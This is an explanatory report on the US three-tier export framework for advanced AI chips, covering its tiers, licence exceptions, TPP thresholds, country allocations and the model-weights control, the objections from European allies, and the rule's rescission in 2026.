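# The US three-tier export framework for advanced AI chips and its validated end-user rules

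## The rule in brief and the export-control terms it uses

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", was a US export regulation that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Firms from the United States and 18 partners made up the top tier and would have continued to buy chips almost freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, formed a restricted tier and remained barred from buying them. Most countries were in the middle tier, where buyers faced quotas unless BIS had approved them in advance as "validated end users", a status that let a data-centre firm receive chips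 without a licence for each shipment.

The three-tier framework no longer applies, so no firm needs validated status and no country has a quota under it. BIS never enforced the rule, disowned it in May 2025 and rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The replacement requires licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, and for chips bound for data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries.

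### Eighteen months on the books

From May 2025 to November 2026, the rule remained in the regulations but was not enforced. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the Federal Register (the US government's official gazette), made the rule effective on 13 January 2025 but gave exporters until 15 May to comply, and until January 2026 for some of the security conditions. It was an interim final rule, meaning that BIS put it into effect before taking public comments.

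On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it was abandoning the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported the department's view that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", loaded companies with regulatory requirements and damaged US diplomatic relations. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reported that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, but that a formal notice in the Federal Register was still to come. Much of the coverage, including Nextgov's headline, treated the rescission as already complete.

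That notice took a year and a half, and the text stayed in place in the meantime. CustomsMobile's copy of the August 2026 regulations still contains an instruction for licence applicants whose goods are going to a country with a quota. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* includes a public dashboard that BIS intended to use to count licensed chips against each country's quota. The dashboard is marked as last updated on 15 January 2025, the day the Federal Register published the rule.

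The delay caused confusion over at least one legal requirement. A 2023 control required a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in embargoed countries, even when the buyer was a subsidiary somewhere else. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement from one section of the regulations to another. Once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the relocated requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it remained in full force wherever the subsidiary was located, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

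BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule, finally removed the framework from the regulations. It uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI", because an executive order requires the substitution. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept two parts of the framework, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach that the 2025 rule had given to US jurisdiction over foreign-made chips.

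### Exports, licences and exceptions

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are authorized by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within one foreign country. If a server assembled in Texas goes to a distributor in Kuala Lumpur, then to a customer in Jakarta, then to another firm in the same business park, it has been exported, reexported and transferred in-country, and BIS can require permission for each step.

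That permission is usually a licence, which BIS grants on application for a particular transaction. A licence exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets an exporter ship without applying if it meets the conditions. The exporter bears the consequences if it did not meet them. Validated end-user status is given to the recipient instead, so any supplier can ship to that recipient within the terms of the approval.

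A licence requirement alone is a poor guide to whether chips will reach a country, because much depends on the review policy, which sets officials' starting position on an application. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to overcome an expected refusal, and in practice many companies do not apply. Case-by-case review falls between the two. BIS can change the review policy without changing the licence requirement. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

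US law can also govern a chip made in Taiwan. Nvidia, a Californian company and the leading designer of AI chips, has most of its chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, and a finished chip may go from there to a buyer in Singapore without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings such a chip under the EAR. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* covers a foreign-made item if it is the "direct product" of specified technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories depend on American design software and machinery, so in practice nearly every leading AI chip is covered.

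A chip can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. An exporter first checks whether the chip is subject to the EAR, then whether sending it to this destination and this user for this purpose requires a licence, and if so, whether an exception is available. Some versions of the foreign direct product rule apply only to items bound for listed countries. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the version for advanced computing to every destination, and BIS kept that extension in November 2026.

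### Which chips count, and how to read a quota

The EAR classify controlled goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced computing chips, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. Each has an "a" paragraph for the most powerful products and a "b" paragraph for a band below. The suffix "z" marks goods that belong to another category, such as encryption equipment, but contain chips at the same level. The 2025 framework applied to 3A090.a, 4A090.a and the corresponding .z items, and left the weaker "b" chips under the existing country-by-country controls.

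A chip's place in these categories depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and AI models consist largely of such steps. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, which explains the factor of 2. In practice, TPP is the data-sheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in the inputs. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

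The Nvidia H100, the standard AI training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 989 × 16, or 15,824. Its TPP is almost the same at 8 bits, because it runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. Using Nvidia's headline speeds often doubles the result, because they assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros, while the regulation counts only dense calculation.

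The threshold for 3A090.a is a TPP of 4,800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualifies if its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold. A few top gaming cards also exceed it, and the EAR have separate, easier exceptions for products not designed or marketed for data centres.

BIS set its quotas in TPP rather than chips, so each quota covers fewer chips as chips improve. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, giving it a TPP of about 36,000. The conversions below use 36,000 for the B200 and 15,824 for the H100. The two quotas come from Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), and the 2026 threshold comes from Morrison Foerster.

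| Limit | TPP | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule: yearly amount for one middle-tier buyer under the low-volume exception | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 | about 750 |
| AI Diffusion Rule: country allocation for 2025 to 2027, for buyers without validated status | 790,000,000 | about 50,000 | about 22,000 |
| November 2026 rule: computing power supplied to companies from embargoed countries or Macau above which the data-centre control applies | 12,000,000 | about 760 | about 330 |

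Counting in TPP prevents buyers from getting round a quota by waiting for faster chips. But TPP is a crude measure because it measures arithmetic speed and not how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, which often decides how well the chip runs a trained model.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The framework followed a series of export controls. In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machinery for making them. BIS later explained in the 2025 rule that it wanted to keep certain foreign militaries and intelligence services from using AI for weapons modelling, battlefield decisions and mass surveillance.

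Under the 2022 criteria, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its processing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, versions of its leading chips with slower connections, which it sold lawfully in China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), issued that October and in force from 17 November, closed this route by dropping the connection-speed test and adopting the TPP thresholds still in use.

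The same package extended licence requirements to more countries, including most of the Gulf, Central Asia and Vietnam. Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023) describes this expansion as a measure against circumvention. BIS also began requiring a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) was headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. This requirement, which later caused the confusion of 2026, meant that sales to a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing firm needed a licence.

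### The gap the 2025 rule was meant to fill

After 2023 a seller still needed no licence to ship H100s to Singapore, Malaysia or Brazil, provided the buyer was not owned from an embargoed country. The control therefore depended almost entirely on the seller knowing who was behind the buyer. No official would have reviewed a sale to a shell company with a concealed owner, or to an honest buyer who then resold the chips. BIS wrote in the 2025 rule that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries "in a range of uncontrolled destinations" to buy controlled chips, citing "credible open-source reporting". Published reporting can establish that the practice existed, but it is weaker evidence of how many chips were bought this way, and the case for worldwide licensing depends a good deal on that number.

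The remedy was to reverse the default and require a licence for every shipment to every country. Sellers then needed either a licence or an exception before shipping chips, and BIS could see many more of the transactions. Because the requirement also burdened every lawful buyer, much of the rule consisted of exceptions.

Ordinary controls on shipments may not apply to remote access, since a company in Shenzhen that rents time on chips in a Malaysian data centre receives no chip. In January 2025, Gibson Dunn called this a loophole that had troubled BIS's drafters for several years, and observed that companies in the restricted tier had increasingly turned to foreign data centres and cloud services since the 2022 and 2023 controls. The AI Diffusion Rule would have addressed the loophole indirectly, by offering exceptions and authorisations to buyers in the top and middle tiers only if they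 did not rent AI computing power to restricted-tier users.

Besides smuggling, BIS worried about where developers would build their next clusters of chips. They were planning clusters many times larger than any that existed, and they were not obliged to build them in the United States or an allied country. In BIS's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan, then the US National Security Advisor, put this concern first, saying that the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries".

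### What BIS said the rule was for, and what was in it

BIS gave three reasons for regulating the spread of AI, one of which favours restricting exports and two of which favour allowing them. Exporting advanced models, or the chips to make them, raises the risk of theft or diversion (the movement of chips to an unauthorised user or country), and BIS said some risk remains even with a trusted buyer in an allied country. But the world cannot get the full economic and social benefit of AI unless approved organisations abroad can obtain chips in quantity, and American developers may need large clusters overseas to keep their lead. BIS concluded that controls should steer where the largest clusters were built and how securely developers stored the most advanced models. It also said a three-year roadmap would give industry some predictability, though it declined to set quotas for later years.

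The rule had these main parts:

- a licence requirement for advanced chips going to any end user in any country;
- a licence exception for buyers from the top tier, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA);
- a licence exception for low volumes, called Low Processing Performance (LPP), which was open to buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries;
- a licence exception for companies that develop, make or store chips, called Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), which is the one that survives;
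- a country allocation for each middle-tier country, with a presumption of approval for licence applications until the country had used it up;
- two forms of validated end-user status for data centres, a universal one for top-tier firms building in many countries and a national one that BIS would grant country by country;
- security conditions for data centres and for stored models;
- a control on model weights.

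Model weights, the last of these, were new to export control. They are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. BIS created a new classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. Running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, 50,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about two months. The 1,700 H100s allowed under the low-volume exception would need more than four and a half years. A single buyer using that exception therefore could not practically have trained a model of the controlled class, but a whole country's allocation, gathered in one place, would have been enough.

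Sending controlled weights abroad would have required a licence, with a presumption of approval for the top tier and of denial elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the top tier could still have placed their own models in middle-tier data centres that met the security standards. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, were exempt. Closed models less powerful than the best open one were also exempt, even if training them took more than 10^26 operations, so the real threshold would have risen each time someone released a stronger open model.

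BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights produced abroad, through a new foreign direct product rule for models trained on chips made with US technology. Gibson Dunn called its scope "breathtaking", since few closed models anywhere would have escaped it. The firm also doubted that BIS could enforce it, because a developer outside the United States might not know of the claim or might decline to submit to it. Enforcement was never tested, because the Commerce Department abandoned the rule before the control's compliance date. BIS deleted ECCN 4E091 in November 2026.

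## Which countries fell into which tier, and why

"Tier" is commentators' shorthand for how BIS grouped countries. BIS used two lists, one of favoured partners and one of countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country fell into the middle tier. A buyer's treatment also depended on who owned it, so a company operating in a top-tier country could still lack top-tier access.

### The three groups

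Paragraph (a) of BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists the top tier. Ten of the 18 partners are European Union members: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight are the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The list also includes the United States, which matters for ownership because it allowed an American company's Irish subsidiary to qualify.

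The restricted tier was Country Group D:5 plus Macau. D:5 is based on US arms embargoes rather than AI concerns, so it lists Haiti and the Central African Republic alongside China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Other members include Belarus, Cambodia, Cuba, Iraq, Myanmar, Syria and Venezuela. Hong Kong was covered because US export regulations treat it as part of China, but Macau had to be added because it is not in D:5.

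Accounts differ on which countries were in D:5. Gibson Dunn included Cyprus and Sudan but not Nicaragua, while Nextgov's *Commerce announces new export control on US AI products* (2025) included Nicaragua but not Cyprus or Sudan. If Gibson Dunn's list is right, chip exports to Cyprus, an EU member, were subject to a presumption of denial, which is stricter than any rule applied to Poland.

That left roughly 150 countries in the middle tier, including strategic partners such as Mexico, Switzerland and Israel (GZERO Media, 2025). Janet Egan, a senior fellow at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, called this group "the real game changer" on a podcast two days after BIS announced the rule (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025, *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule*). Earlier controls had singled out particular countries, whereas this rule classified the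 whole world.

| Middle-tier country | Why its placing stood out | Did data-centre AI chips already need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Close US partner and trade hub; one of the five countries in the November 2026 rule | No |
| Malaysia | Data-centre hub; one of the five | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Wanted far more chips than it had; BIS has since eased its treatment | Yes, since 2023 |
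| Saudi Arabia | Wanted far more chips than it had | Yes, since 2023 |
| India | Already among the EAR's most favoured destinations | No |
| Israel | Close security partner | No |
| Switzerland | Neutral, and outside the EU | No |
| Poland | EU and NATO member bordering Russia and Belarus | No |
| Portugal | EU member and founding member of NATO | No |
| Brazil | One of the five | No |
| Mexico | Shares a trade agreement with the United States and Canada | No |

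The effect of being placed in the middle tier depended on the rules a country already faced. Buyers in Poland and Singapore, who could purchase the chips freely, would have become subject to a quota. Buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia had needed a licence for each shipment since 2023, and Heim, an AI researcher at the RAND research institute, pointed out to Frazier and colleagues that officials had negotiated the conditions in private. Under the rule, those two countries would have had published terms and ways to avoid applying for a licence each time. The UAE has since received better treatment than the middle tier would have allowed. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, BIS has moved it into a more favourable country group and lets certain approved recipients there buy advanced chips without a licence.

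### The test of location and headquarters

An exporter had to know where the chips were going and where the buyer and its ultimate parent were headquartered. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the regulatory text, which can be reduced to four questions, taken in order.

1. Is any of the three places in Macau or Country Group D:5? If so, the exporter needed a licence, and BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial.
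2. Are all three places in the top tier? If so, the exporter could use License Exception AIA and needed no licence.
3. Is at least one of them in the top tier? If so, the exporter needed a licence unless another exception applied, and BIS would start from a presumption of approval. Whether a quota also applied is less clear.
4. Are all three in the middle tier? If so, the exporter again needed a licence or another exception, and BIS would presume approval only until the country had used up its allocation.

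A single link to the restricted tier excluded a buyer. Buyers could get unlimited quantities without a licence only if all three places were in the top tier.

A German company with no foreign parent might have wanted 10,000 H100s for a data centre in Frankfurt. Because the data centre, the company's headquarters and any parent's headquarters would all be in Germany, the exporter could have used licence exception AIA to ship the chips without a licence or a quota.

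If the same company wants the chips for a data centre in Malaysia, AIA no longer covers the sale, because the chips are leaving the top tier, and the exporter needs a licence. The application gets a presumption of approval because the company is headquartered in Germany. Read literally, however, the provision on country allocations also covers this export, because it applies to any destination outside the top tier. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* resolved the overlap in the German company's favour by treating the allocations as a policy for "all other exports". The provision's heading, which refers to "all other destinations", supports that reading.

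Even so, the German purchase could have left fewer chips for Malaysian buyers. BIS said in its published answers that chips licensed to a company without validated status would count against the host country's allocation. The German company would therefore have used part of Malaysia's 790 million TPP, even if its own application could still be approved after that allocation ran out. It could have avoided this by obtaining universal validated status, because chips for validated firms did not count against a country's allocation.

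In the reverse case, a Malaysian company wants chips for a data centre in Germany. It cannot use AIA because of where it is headquartered. Under Perkins Coie's reading, the sale gets a presumption of approval because the chips are going to a top-tier country. Gibson Dunn read the rule more strictly, placing any entity with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the top tier in a lower one, wherever it operated. On that reading, the quota policy would have governed the sale, but it is unclear which quota would have applied, because BIS planned to count chips by the destination on the licence and Germany had no allocation. BIS abandoned the rule before anyone had to settle the question.

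The last case is a Singapore company whose parent is in Beijing. It fails the first question, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore, and it could not have used AIA or the exception for low volumes. Little changed for this buyer, because BIS had required a licence for such sales since 2023. Exporters could still send restricted-tier buyers some consumer chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres, provided they notified BIS at least 25 days ahead and met the other conditions.

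### What the top-tier exception required

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated that "no restrictions apply to chip sales to 18 key allies and partners". This was nearly true for a company based in one of those countries and buying chips for its own use there, but the exception still required paperwork and commitments that continued after the sale.

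Under eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, the government's online copy of the provision, the exporter first had to give the buyer the chips' export classification and obtain a signed certificate. One certificate per buyer was enough. With each shipment, the exporter also had to state in writing which goods it was sending under the exception. It had to file the certificate with BIS only if the buyer's cumulative total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. This limit appears in the provision's reporting paragraph, although the opening paragraph, read alone, suggests that every certificate went to BIS.

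In the certificate, the buyer agreed not to pass the chips to any entity whose location, headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the top tier, unless BIS gave permission. The buyer also agreed not to rent the chips to such an entity for training a model powerful enough to fall under the control on model weights. A cloud company in Munich could have rented H100s to a start-up in Warsaw to run a chatbot or train a small model, but it would have needed permission from BIS to rent them for training a model that powerful or to move the servers to its own subsidiary in Warsaw.

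On 16 January 2025, a day after the rule appeared in the Federal Register, BIS narrowed the AIA exception. For several categories of chip, the designer now mattered as well as the buyer, because AIA covered only products from designers that counted as approved or authorised under the EAR.

### BIS's criteria and the countries that did not fit

BIS gave two reasons for choosing the 18, which Gibson Dunn quotes. Their governments had "implemented measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies", and their economies would encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners.

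Outside observers explained the tiers differently. Gibson Dunn thought US officials believed that all the middle-tier countries had yet to adopt American-style controls on AI chips and computing power. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), a critical commentary, described the 18 top-tier countries as allies that had explicitly sided with Washington on China, above all on export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, saw them as a mixture of intelligence partners, countries in the chip supply chain and close NATO allies. Heim said he could not speak to how officials had picked the middle tier, but noted that every American ally in the semiconductor supply chain was in the top tier.

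Carnegie's mixture of criteria fits the list best. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom share intelligence with the United States as members of the "Five Eyes". Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and the United States needs their cooperation for its controls on China to work.

The omissions are harder to explain. The top tier included 12 of America's 31 NATO allies, with Spain on the list but not Portugal. It also included Ireland but not Switzerland, although both are militarily neutral. A general lack of export-control capacity does not explain these choices either, since Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and India were all in Country Group A:5, the EAR's existing list of highly trusted destinations. Taiwan was in the less favoured group A:6, yet it was in the top tier for AI chips.

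So BIS either applied a stricter standard specific to AI chips, as Gibson Dunn supposed, or gave weight to factors other than export controls. The two criteria are too general to show which. Egan praised the rule for its openness, because governments usually make such national security decisions "in a black box". Anyone could read the conditions that buyers had to meet, but the choice of countries was much less open, since the Polish or Swiss government could not have worked out from the criteria what it had to change.

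### The European objection

The rule left 17 of the EU's 27 members outside the top tier. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists them. Most are in the east of the EU: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Austria, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania and Bulgaria. The other five are Greece, Cyprus, Malta, Portugal and Luxembourg. Members of the Parliament complained that sorting member states into different tiers challenged the working of the single market and endangered the EU's common approach to AI.

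A Polish company could not have used the AIA exception to equip a data centre in Frankfurt, and a German company that had used it could not have moved the servers to Warsaw without US permission. Most goods with civilian and military uses cross borders inside the EU without an export licence, so the rule would have added a US permission requirement to trade within the single market.

Free movement within the EU also gave BIS a reason for caution, because a company in Madrid could send a server to Sofia without any government's approval. Dividing the EU into two tiers did not add a government check on such shipments. The division relied on the Madrid company to keep the promise in its certificate, and BIS could have asked buyers in all 27 countries for the same kind of promise, not to resell outside the EU.

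The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, which expressed concern about limits on "selected EU Member States and their companies". Virkkunen and Šefčovič argued that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's economic and security interest, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". They had already raised the matter with the Biden administration and hoped to take it up with the next one. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the controls could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers.

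### Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and India

The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) warned in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* that the limits could harm Poland's digitalisation strategy for 2035. It expected them to deter leading top-tier companies from building data centres in middle-tier countries, and thought those countries might have to import the most advanced models instead of developing their own. It also warned that unequal access could cause friction between EU members.

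*Trump Should Support European AI Allies*, from CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on Europe, described the Polish and Baltic governments as deeply concerned and, by some accounts, furious. Their countries had aligned themselves closely with American strategic and economic goals, but the rule grouped them with countries that had not. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, also noted that the NATO allies nearest to Russia felt slighted. Both are secondhand accounts of government opinion, and CEPA was arguing for a change in the allies' favour. Still, the grievance is easy to believe, because the rule treated Poland as a less reliable partner than Spain even though Poland had far more reason to fear Russia.

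A commentary in The Washington Times (2025) called Portugal's placing "a policy mistake", also objected to the exclusion of Switzerland and Poland, and attributed the scheme to "optics, not facts". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) took a more moderate position that May, arguing for keeping the tiers but treating India, Israel and Poland better. These are American arguments on other countries' behalf, so they are weak evidence of what officials in Bern, Jerusalem or New Delhi thought. Egan told Frazier and colleagues that some countries were "affronted", but did not name them.

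Portugal's and Poland's supporters could accept a top tier and ask only that it include more countries, but The Diplomat's commentary objected to dividing countries into tiers at all. It argued that the division would create a world order in which a small group of countries dominated the rest, and predicted that the division would backfire.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the rule answered that the tiers were not based on friendship with the United States. Heim pointed to smuggling and remote access, both of which can happen in a friendly country. An allied government may still lack the laws or inspectors to detect either. CSIS added that a country with few chips beyond its own needs has less spare computing power to divert.

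This reply is a good reason to monitor sales to allies, but it doesn't justify the particular line BIS drew between them. It gives no reason to think chips would leak more readily from Poland than from Germany, and BIS accepted that some risk remained even with trusted buyers in allied countries. The argument about quantity would apply to Spain as much as to Portugal.

Defenders also stressed that the middle tier was not an embargo, since its buyers still had several routes to chips. According to the White House, a government could double its country's cap, from the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips to 100,000, through an agreement aligning its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States.

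A country could therefore move up, but only partway. An agreement would have put it in paragraph (b) of the supplement, which raised its quota, rather than paragraph (a), which removed the quota. Polish companies still could not have used AIA, and the single market would have remained split unless BIS amended the top-tier list. Paragraph (b) listed no countries in BIS's published version of 25 February 2025.

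Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who issued the rule, did not treat the lists as final. She told reporters that "no rule is perfect", and Nextgov reported that she expected the next administration to make changes after hearing from partner countries, experts and industry during the 120-day comment period. Officials could have resolved much of the European complaint in that time by adding 17 countries to paragraph (a), but the Trump administration dropped the whole framework instead.

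## Buying chips in a middle-tier country without validated status

A company in Warsaw or Kuala Lumpur that BIS had not validated would have had two ways to buy data-centre AI chips under the AI Diffusion Rule. For a small order, its supplier could use a licence exception, and the chips would not count against the country's quota. For a larger order, the supplier had to apply for a licence, and BIS would count the chips against the quota.

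### The low-volume exception

License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP) let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips in a calendar year without a licence. The White House described this as a limit of roughly 1,700 chips per order, but the BIS rule applied the limit to everything the buyer received under the exception that year, from all suppliers combined. At 15,824 TPP each, the limit allowed 1,699 H100s. The allowance reset each January, so a buyer who used all of it each year could have received 5,097 H100s between 2025 and the end of 2027.

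For this purpose, the "buyer" was the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a group's subsidiaries shared a single allowance. Groups headquartered in the top tier could instead count chips they owned against the operator's allowance. For example, a Danish leasing company could have supplied servers to a Polish hospital and counted the chips against the hospital's allowance instead of its own.

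For buyers outside the restricted tier, the procedure had four steps, none of which required BIS to approve anything:

1. Before the first shipment, the buyer signed a certificate. It acknowledged that the supplier was using LPP, promised not to pass the chips to a prohibited user or use, and confirmed that it had not already received 26.9 million TPP under the exception that year.
2. If a shipment reached 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, the exporter emailed BIS before sending it.
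3. Within 30 days of any shipment, however small, the exporter emailed BIS a copy of the certificate.
4. A buyer that reached the annual limit had to tell BIS itself.

The exporter also had to sell directly to the buyer. BIS ruled out sales through distributors and transfers between firms within a country, because chips could be diverted each time they changed hands. An ordinary customer, such as a university that normally bought its servers from a local reseller, would have had to find a supplier abroad willing to sell to it.

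According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of chip orders, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations, were small enough for the LPP exception, which would speed them up. But it would do so only where buyers already needed a licence, as in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. A Polish or Malaysian university had previously needed neither a licence nor a certificate, so the exception added a small amount of paperwork.

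Even the Gulf buyers may not have benefited, because of what looks like a drafting error. A separate section of the regulations listed the only exceptions that exporters could use for advanced chips going to Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which BIS had brought under licensing in 2023. LPP was missing from that list, although the LPP section itself excluded only Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and BIS described the exception the same way in the rule's preamble. Even if the omission was a mistake, the list restricted all licence exceptions, so a cautious exporter could not have ignored it.

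The error mattered most in the first months. BIS explained on its public information page that companies could start using the exceptions immediately rather than wait for the May 2025 compliance date. By the end of January, a notice to exporters, *New BIS License Type C75* (2025), had announced a code for LPP shipments in the government's export filing system. Only buyers who already needed a licence had reason to use the exception that early, and most of them were in the countries the list appeared to shut out.

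### A licence under the country allocation

A buyer that wanted more than LPP allowed needed its supplier to apply for a licence. BIS required a separate application for each country with an allocation. The applicant had to state the total TPP of each item and attach a purchase order or an equivalent firm contract, which could be conditional on the licence. BIS would generally license no more than the quantity in the contract. The licence would normally last one year, compared with four years for most other goods, and the exporter had to ship within that time.

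BIS reviewed these applications under a presumption of approval until it had licensed 790 million TPP for the country, enough for 49,924 H100s. Every middle-tier country had the same allocation for the whole period from 2025 to 2027, so Malta's was as large as India's. One passage of the preamble implies an annual allocation, because it describes BIS adding up the chips licensed "in a given calendar year", but the total is cumulative from 2025 in the regulation itself and in another passage of the preamble.

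BIS would review applications above the cap of 790 million TPP under a "policy of denial". Applications for China and the other arms-embargoed countries faced a "presumption of denial", which an applicant can try to overcome. On paper, a Polish application over the cap therefore faced a firmer refusal than a Chinese one, although the Polish buyer could still use the LPP license exception or seek validated status.

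The allocation was supposed to limit a country's installed base, the chips in place there at any one time. BIS said in the preamble that chips would stop counting once their owner lost, broke, moved or resold them. But it planned to measure how much of the allocation had been used by adding up the TPP on the licences it had granted, which is a different quantity. A supplier might ship only half of what its licence allowed, and BIS did not explain whether the other half would return to the allocation when the licence expired. BIS also might not have heard about broken chips, since it required regular reports on such losses only from validated firms.

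Counting licences also left a gap at the start. BIS said it would count exports from the day the rule took effect, in January 2025, but exporters could ship to Poland or Malaysia without a licence until 15 May. If only licensed chips counted, buyers in those countries had four months to stock up outside the quota. Exports to the UAE already needed a licence, so buyers there had no such opportunity.

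BIS intended to compile its public dashboard from the purchase orders and publish only totals, so a company could have checked how much of its country's allocation was left without seeing who had used the rest.

### How a government could double the allocation

An agreement with the United States could raise a middle-tier country's allocation to as much as 1.58 billion TPP. The increase was not automatic, and BIS could grant less than the full amount.

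The official accounts differ on what the government had to offer. The White House listed clean energy among the conditions, but the rule did not mention it in connection with the increase. In the rule, BIS asked for a commitment to protect advanced chips "consistent with U.S. national security interests". It did not specify which laws, inspections or promises would be enough, so a government would have had to find out by negotiating.

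The State and Commerce Departments were to lead those talks. A company that wanted more than the allocation allowed could prompt them by saying so in its licence application and naming the officials in its own government whom BIS should contact. If the talks succeeded, BIS would add the country to paragraph (b) of the supplement. That paragraph was still empty in late July 2025.

### Three buyers in one country

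Suppose three locally owned firms in one middle-tier country want H100s in the second half of 2025. None has validated status, and BIS has not yet licensed any chips for that country. A research institute wants 1,500, a telecoms company wants 15,000 and a cloud company wants 40,000. BIS decides on the telecoms company's application first.

| Buyer | H100s wanted | TPP | Route and result | Country allocation left |
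|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research institute | 1,500 | 23,736,000 | LPP; no licence needed | 790,000,000 |
| Telecoms company | 15,000 | 237,360,000 | Licence; presumption of approval | 552,640,000 |
| Cloud company | 40,000 | 632,960,000 | Licence for no more than 34,924 chips | 2,624 |

The research institute signs its certificate, and its supplier notifies BIS in advance if it sends all the chips in one shipment. The institute could buy another 199 H100s that year. The institute's chips do not count against the allocation, so the full 790 million TPP is still available and the telecoms company gets everything it asked for.

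The cloud company would have been 5,076 chips short of its 40,000-chip order. BIS did not say how it would treat an application that only partly fit under the cap. Officials might have approved 34,924 chips and refused the rest, or returned the whole application and told the supplier to submit a smaller contract. If BIS had decided on the cloud company's application first, that company would have received all 40,000 chips, and the telecoms company could have had only 9,924, leaving it 5,076 short instead.

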